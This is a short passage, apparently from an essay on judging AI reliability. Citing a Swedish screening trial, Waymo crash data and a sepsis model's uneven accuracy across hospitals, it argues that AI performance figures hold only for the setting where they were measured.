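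Most uses of AI can tolerate far more than one failure in a billion hours, and the reply has more force there. The Swedish trial measured how screening performed with the AI system in place, and Waymo's cars have driven enough miles on city streets for the company to estimate their injury crash rate. Each figure applies to the setting where it was measured. Sensors of the same type fail at roughly the same rate in every aircraft operating under the same conditions, but the first sepsis model's accuracy varied widely between hospitals that all used the same weights.
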